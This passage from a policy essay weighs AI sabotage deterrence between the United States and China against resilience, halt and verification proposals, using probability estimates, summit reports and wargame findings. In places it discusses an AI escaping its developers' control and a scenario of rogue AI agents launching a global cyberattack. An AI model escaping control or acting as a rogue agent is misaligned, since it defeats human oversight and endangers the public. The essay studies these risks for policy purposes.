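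The American government shows no sign of holding back. Trump ruled out a slowdown after meeting Xi in September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI publishes figures on how quickly its agents are taking over its research, which would be reckless if it thought China might attack to stop AI from recursively improving itself. OpenAI paused training in 2026, but it did so because of its own accidents.

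The following invented numbers show how much secrecy matters. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 40% chance that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the public would still have heard no warnings, because governments gave them privately. If it doesn't, the chance of hearing none is 95%. Hearing no warnings should then lower the estimate from 40% to only about 30%. Now suppose the chance that the leading government would openly refuse to slow down is 20% if MAIM is in force and 80% if it isn't. The open refusal then lowers the estimate from 30% to about 10%.

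A defender of MAIM could reply that rivals have little reason to threaten anyone until a recursion is close. If that is right, MAIM is a forecast and doesn't describe how states behave now.

### Delaney's forecast

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that the forecast will come true, which he gets by multiplying the chances of his three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will fear losing its power, because he expects the country to become much more aware of AI as AI's effects become obvious, though its establishment may still find talk of world dominance too futuristic. He gives sabotage a 60% chance because he thinks the strategic case for it is strong but officials would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. They would find it easier if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, because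 a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and Americans would much rather avoid a major war.

The table gives the total when one of the three figures changes and the other two stay the same.

| Figure changed | Total if it is 30% | Delaney's total | Total if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power (70%) | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| China sabotages American AI (60%) | 13% | 25% | 38% |
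| The United States backs down (60%) | 13% | 25% | 38% |

Small errors in the same direction in all three figures matter about as much as a large error in one. The total should be 15% if each figure is ten points too high, and 39% if each is ten points too low.

Delaney calls the three claims "largely independent". He can multiply their probabilities even if they aren't, because each probability already assumes that the earlier claims are true. But if the claims are dependent, a change to one figure may require changes to the others. Suppose Washington commits itself to severe retaliation, and the chance that it would back down falls from 60% to 40%. With the other figures unchanged, the product falls to 17%. China would probably also be less willing to attack after such a commitment, as Delaney acknowledges. If the chance of sabotage also falls to 40%, the product is 11%.

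The estimate also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States chooses not to race because it expects sabotage. Delaney's second claim is true only if sabotage actually delays American AI, so his 25% covers cases in which deterrence fails at first and the United States gives in after an attack. He mentions the possibility that Washington would hold back before any attack, but gives no probability for it. If there were a 10% chance of this, and his 25% applied to the remaining cases, the total probability would rise to about 33%. Whether the resulting slowdown would last for years is a separate question, which he thinks depends mainly on verification.

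### How do Chinese officials and experts see superintelligence?

Delaney's 70% depends on what Beijing would believe. Some prominent Chinese scientists take the danger of losing control seriously. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Under the headline "Better slow than sorry", China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed parts of his interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on why safety should come first. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, but state media would hardly have given them so much space if the party wanted to suppress them.

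Some people who work on these dangers are also close to the Chinese government. The leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment finds their claim to have the government's support credible, but says the exact relationship is unclear.

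MIRI wants an international halt and was looking for promising signs, so its collection probably makes Chinese experts seem more worried than they are. Other Chinese writers on AI have different concerns. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di thinks China is competing with the United States for customers and data in third countries, and can win with open-source models and low prices. He worries about unemployment and inequality. Someone who sees the competition this way has little reason to sabotage an American lab.

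Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing gives priority to long-term development, much as Kyle Chan later told Congress. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary, and that the state is building computing centres and funding research to achieve it. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu sells cloud computing and has the same reasons as American executives to say this. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can fund AGI research and still expect most of the benefit to come from using AI in factories and hospitals.

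Chinese scholars follow the American debate. Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) discusses a RAND report on AGI strategy, and a publication from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, argues that Chinese and American leaders should discuss AI safety when they meet. None of these sources suggests stopping an American project by force. They discuss accidents, jobs and markets much more than the prospect of an American superintelligence ending China's status as a great power.

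Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. So his figure of 70% looks too high for what Beijing believes now, though he is estimating what it would believe later, when AI is more capable. Chinese intelligence assessments would be much better evidence, but they are secret.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

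The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about the subjects that matter most for MAIM. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the summit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

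*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But the Chinese announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one, refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference mostly reflects Trump's dislike of the term AI. Still, anyone who wants the two countries to agree on a red line at superintelligence will now have to explain that they mean something narrower than AI in general.

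Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In her November analysis, Lonergan sees these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so might stop an accident from escalating. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is an example. She argues that the US-China arrangements are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power between them or include any enforcement or verification. China also said in its account of the summit that AI must stay under human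 control, which Lonergan compares to a 2024 agreement between the US and China to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

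The United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls slow a rival's AI, but here the leader is holding back the country behind it, whereas MAIM is mainly about rivals restraining the leader.

The new channel could be very useful if, for example, an American company's AI broke into a Chinese ministry. But neither government has announced a limit on recursion or talks about an escalation ladder. Two governments worried about accidents might have made the same agreements without any threat of sabotage, so the summits provide no real support for MAIM. They do show that rivals can start talking about AI without an open threat, but the agreements fall far short of the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope such threats would produce.

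### What simulations add

Nobody has yet seen how governments respond to a rival close to superintelligence, so researchers have used role-playing games to simulate it. The longest-running is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 and took its present form by 2020. Players represent governments and technology companies competing to develop "radically transformative AI". In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

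In the games, espionage was widespread, and players very often stole model weights or algorithms. Companies usually raced, and they often neglected safety internally while telling governments they cared about it. When a race divided the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players found it hard to agree to slow down, and deception was common when they did agree. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. The facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games.

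These results partly support MAIM, because players who were losing saw a reason to attack. But the leader often kept going until somebody attacked it, which means deterrence had failed. David Abecassis saw much the same in his exercises.

The evidence from Intelligence Rising is also weaker than 43 games might suggest. The findings come from an outside interviewer's questions to three senior facilitators, so they are recollections and judgements, not counts of what happened. Even exact counts would have limited value. If the losing side had attacked in half of the games, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. The estimate would also apply only to this game, which its designers built around a race and intended partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks.

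Players may also misjudge the people they represent. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. These players would presumably find it even harder to act as China's leaders would.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) uses a different format, in which participants face a crisis in American national or economic security that is also an early sign of a future transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads them in working out what the crisis means for the United States. The exercise can reveal gaps in American planning, but it is much less informative about whether Beijing would order sabotage.

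Small changes in the players or rules can alter a game's outcome. In an exercise described in War on the Rocks, AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. Earlier research had led the organisers to expect escalation, but the countries avoided war in the first two rounds, even after one got new tactical nuclear weapons. A game can show that a sequence of decisions is possible and help people find weaknesses in a plan, but because its outcome is so sensitive to the setup, it can't provide a reliable probability for any of Delaney's three claims.

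Games with Chinese participants should be better evidence about how each country interprets the other's actions. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation between American and Chinese teams that Swaine helped organise. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, while the Chinese saw preparations for combat. This was one game and wasn't about sabotaging AI, but it is relevant because MAIM depends on each side recognising that the other's attack is meant to be limited.

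## Would restraint or resilience be more stable?

Most critics of MAIM want states to protect themselves better or agree to slow down. Either policy could make a government less inclined to attack a rival's AI projects, but it could also just postpone the temptation or shift it to a different target.

### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups ways to avert an attack by how they affect the attacker. Protection makes the attack less likely to succeed, the threat of retaliation increases the harm the attacker expects to suffer, and reassurance makes the attacker more content to leave things as they are.

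A government can protect AI projects by intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening its facilities, and keeping spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. These measures are expensive, and tighter security may slow the government's own research. Mueller also warns that protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can choose a part that is still exposed. A rival that can't reach a datacentre might attack a chip factory, a power line or the engineers instead.

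Retaliation costs less to prepare, because the United States and China already have large armed forces. But a threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. It might accept the loss of its own weaker project to wreck the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat. One way to make the threat more credible is to put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead advise putting datacentres in remote places, but this makes an attack easier to order because it would kill fewer people.

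Reassurance addresses the fear that could lead a state to attack. Mueller's examples include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about AI development, and deliberately leaving AI facilities exposed. He expects rewards to work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. But reassurance is slow, because a suspicious government notices whatever fits its suspicions and trusts actions more than words. Mueller thinks reassurance may work better for now with other countries than between the United States and China.

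These approaches can conflict. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but also improve its ability to attack, and forces that can retaliate can also strike first. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines protection and reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements.

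Restraint would mean that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate other countries. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a basis for further agreements.

In the worked example on striking first, an attack on suspicion was worth 2 to a government that saw a 20% chance that its rival's project was dangerous. A promise not to attack would hold if the government would lose more than 2 by breaking it. But if the government came to see a 40% chance of danger, the attack would be worth 12, so a promise that holds in calm times could fail in a crisis, when it is needed.

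A promise not to attack also helps the leading state more than the trailing one, because the leader's projects are the likelier target. The trailing state needs assurance that the leader won't use superintelligence to dominate it, and *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war particularly plausible when a state can't credibly give that assurance. Restraint in how Washington uses its present AI systems might help, but it can't bind a future president who has much stronger AI.

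**Intelligence.** The United States would try to learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and build a system for reporting accidents and misuse. Mazarr expects this intelligence to become more important than intelligence about rival armed forces. Better information should prevent some attacks on harmless projects. But if China found American spies inside a datacentre, it would have to decide whether they were preparing to break the promise.

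The United States would keep investing in AI, and in society's ability to use it, so that it never fell decisively behind. Neither state has much reason to fear domination if the other isn't far ahead. But each will probably want a safety margin over the other, and Roussel and colleagues found that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Staying level may make war less likely but do little to prevent a hurried developer from losing control of its AI.

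Mazarr considers resilience the most important element. It would protect the AI industry through concealment, dispersal, active defence, hardening and spare capacity. It would also protect society through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, practice at operating when important systems fail, and work on keeping AI under control. He wants an equivalent of the secure second strike, so that no state could expect to escape retaliation if it attacked with the help of superintelligence.

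A more resilient society loses less if a rival gets ahead, so its government has less reason to attack, even if the rival has promised nothing. In the worked example, if resilience cut the harm from domination from 100 to 60, attacking on suspicion would be worth −2 instead of 2. Hardening a datacentre, by contrast, may lead the rival to attack while it still can. A state could strengthen its hospitals, power grid and nuclear forces without burying its datacentres.

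The strategy relies on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He thinks leaders will be able to see this, which should calm them. But leaders who expect a sudden advantage may behave differently. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues described, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In such a crisis, leaders might also set aside a formal doctrine of restraint.

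### AGI Rideout

Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the race for AGI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the race goes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down.

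*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog review, gives a second-hand account of the strategy's details. It says the strategy rejects large-scale preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because they could lead to catastrophic escalation. Mueller's chapter also warned that such attacks could trigger a major war. According to the review, the strategy also calls for a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would help the United States spot new threats and respond faster.

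According to the review, an all-out race depends on too many things going right. The United States has to reach AGI first, gain the benefits quickly and keep them. Rivals must not attack in the meantime, and society has to cope with the disruption. If each of these five conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 17%.

Rideout should make the United States less likely to attack China, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. Its effect on China is less clear. Chinese leaders would see the leader in AI making its projects harder to stop, and the review points out that they might take this as preparation for a bid for dominance. In the 1970s, some American analysts similarly took Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow thought it could survive and win a nuclear war.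 The strategy would be most stable if China became equally resilient, so Washington should welcome some Chinese measures that made China harder to coerce.

Speed is the other difficulty. If a defence against a new weapon takes two years to build, a recursion that speeds up AI research tenfold would give the rival 20 years of ordinary AI progress in that time, though much less progress in weapons that have to be manufactured. Rideout is therefore more convincing against new missiles or submarine sensors than against a hacking tool that a rival can use as soon as its AI has written it.

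### Would a halt remove the reason to attack?

Barnett and Scher compare four possible regimes, including sabotage deterrence. Under Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. Under a US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and gain control over AI development worldwide. Light-Touch leaves companies largely free of regulation. Threat of Sabotage is their broader version of MAIM. They rate the risks as follows.

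| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades, until researchers understood how to build such systems safely. They accept that a halt is not politically achievable now, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, so they want to build the off-switch first. Even a government that doubts the danger might want the ability to stop.

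If both states have halted their AI projects, neither has much reason to attack. If one then suspects the other of cheating, its reason to attack may be stronger than before the halt, because a secret project would have no competition. A halt is therefore safe only while states can detect and stop a violation within the breakout time, which is how long a cheating state needs to succeed.

Suppose an agreement leaves each state with so few chips that it would need 24 months to build a forbidden system in secret, and that rivals need six months to detect and stop the project. If better algorithms divide the computing power required by *g* each year, the safety margin disappears after

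ln(24/6)/ln *g* years.

With *g* at 3, that is only 15 months. If restrictions on research cut *g* to 1.5, it is about three and a half years. An agreement that only capped the number of chips would therefore soon become unsafe, and states would have to limit research as well or keep reducing the number of chips. Barnett and Scher compare such reductions to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships. If AIs could already do AI research by themselves, cheating might require few chips, and states might have to delete those systems too. Proving that no copies remained would be difficult.

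Barnett and Scher say that if an agreement to halt were broken, states could return to a standoff based on sabotage. So a halt doesn't remove sabotage altogether, but a government that caught a rival cheating would at least be responding to the breach of an agreed rule rather than guessing at its rival's intentions.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers any AI treaty vulnerable because a state could gain so much by cheating. He proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks it should lose more than they gained. Other states could hardly punish a state that had already won by cheating, but Manheim suggests that the superintelligence might carry out the punishment. This would require an AI that cared about fairness to everyone but had still been willing to help the cheating state win. A government that controlled the AI's training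 would have strong reason to make it loyal to that government instead.

A joint slowdown is less demanding than a halt. In one version that Barnett and Scher discuss, the United States and China slowly make their AI systems more capable while each constantly monitors the other. This would preserve more of the benefits of AI and give both states less reason to cheat. But they object that researchers can't yet reliably tell safe progress from dangerous progress, so both states could keep to the agreement and still lose control of their AI systems.

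Companies might also slow down without a treaty. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause but wants a fallback in case the race continues. Under the fallback, companies that take the danger seriously would work together and pause for as long as their lead lasted. They would do safety research with nearly superintelligent AIs, then release a safer system just before their competitors caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous. One danger is that a rival state would see a group of American companies holding nearly superintelligent AI and intending to finish it first. Unless the rival could verify the pause, it might see this as its last chance to attack.

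*Against racing to AGI* argues that states should cooperate out of national self-interest. Racing might make sense if a rival were certain to race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that is implausible, and that each state can influence what the other does. In the payoffs given earlier, racing alone was worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose China would hold back with a probability of 10% if the United States raced, and 60% if it didn't. Racing would then be worth 1.3 to the United States and restraint 1.8. If the United States' choice had no effect on China's, racing would always be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the example shows that the better choice depends heavily on whether one state's restraint makes the other's more likely.

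They prefer cooperation to deterrence because cooperation has benefits of its own, and they give deterrence only a "perhaps". That ranking seems right, because the states lose some time if cooperation fails, whereas failed deterrence may involve an attack on a nuclear power.

### Exposed or protected?

Supporters of MAIM want states to leave AI projects open to mild sabotage, whereas Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want states to protect them better. A government cannot fully follow both recommendations for the same datacentre.

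Supporters of MAIM can object that resilience may let a dangerous project continue. A bunker that keeps out a foreign missile also protects an AI that has escaped its developers' control. If the United States and China both hardened their projects, neither could easily stop the other's mistake. Resilient hospitals and power stations might not save either country from a hostile superintelligence. Mazarr's gradual path makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

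Supporters of resilience can reply that vulnerability invites attacks from others besides the intended attacker. Barnett and Scher ask how a state could expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors". An unpatched flaw that lets Chinese intelligence stop a runaway system also lets Russia frame China for an attack, or a criminal steal the model.

Whether projects should be left exposed to sabotage depends heavily on how bad an AI catastrophe would be compared with a war between great powers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance over a decade that a project will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it, that sabotage would prevent half of these catastrophes, and that nobody could stop a hardened project. Leaving projects exposed would then lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. If the catastrophe would be as bad as the war, exposure is worthwhile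 only if it adds less than five points to the risk of war. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, exposure could add up to 50 points and still be worthwhile. Somebody who expects human extinction therefore has good reason to accept a lot of vulnerability. Mazarr expects a series of separate and limited dangers, which is a good reason to reject it.

Hardening datacentres early would be a partial compromise. In the worked example, an attack on suspicion was worth −3 to a government that saw only a 10% chance of danger, so a state that finished hardening while its rivals were that unworried would probably not provoke an attack. The same work could be very dangerous after signs of a recursion had appeared. Burying a datacentre takes years, so a government that waits until it feels threatened may still be doing the work when those signs appear. Early hardening also leaves the problem of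 a protected project that goes wrong.

The joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would deal with that problem better. A state could protect its datacentres against missiles, thieves and hackers but let its rival halt a forbidden training run by an agreed procedure. The rival would then have less reason to attack before the defences were finished. But both governments would have to trust that the switch worked and that nobody else could use it.

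### What both camps could accept

Supporters of MAIM and of resilience could agree on protecting society, as long as this didn't mean fortifying AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues already worry about unfixed flaws in power and water systems, and their proposal doesn't depend on hospitals being easy to hack. In his RAND paper on the AI pentathlon, Jackson writes that managing AI accidents well may become a national advantage, so a government could justify paying for protection without expecting superintelligence. The two camps might still disagree about power stations that serve datacentres, because a saboteur may want to cut off the datacentres' electricity.

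The United States and China could also agree to cooperate against terrorists. Mazarr suggests that they coordinate to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists. Neither government would have to trust the other's intentions towards it, because an engineered pandemic would harm both.

Mueller calls the ability to attribute attacks unequivocally desirable, since it supports threats of retaliation without making anybody's AI harder to stop. It would also help after accidents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. For MAIM's supporters, better attribution has drawbacks as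 well as benefits. It would make covert sabotage riskier, but it would also make it harder for a third state to frame one of the rivals, or for a government to blame a rival for a bug in its own software.

Crisis communication has fewer drawbacks. Under MAIM, a government needs a way to explain that an attack on a training run is not the start of a war. Under Resilient Equilibrium, it needs a way to ask about a suspicious event while keeping its promise not to attack. Under a halt, it needs a way to report an accident before its rival mistakes it for cheating. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could serve all these purposes if the two governments agreed on who would answer it and which incidents to report.

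Verification research may be the most valuable of the shared measures, because governments can fund it now and decide later how to use it. Supporters of MAIM need it to recognise a recursion before they threaten sabotage, as Arnold stressed in AI Frontiers. Mazarr's approach depends on better information to limit fear, and the halt that Barnett and Scher propose depends on it for enforcement. Alexander also lists verification technology among the preparations for a pause treaty. One real risk is that inspectors would learn where a rival's most important chips are, and therefore what to bomb. Researchers could reduce this risk by designing methods that confirm what a datacentre is doing while revealing as little as possible about how to disable it.
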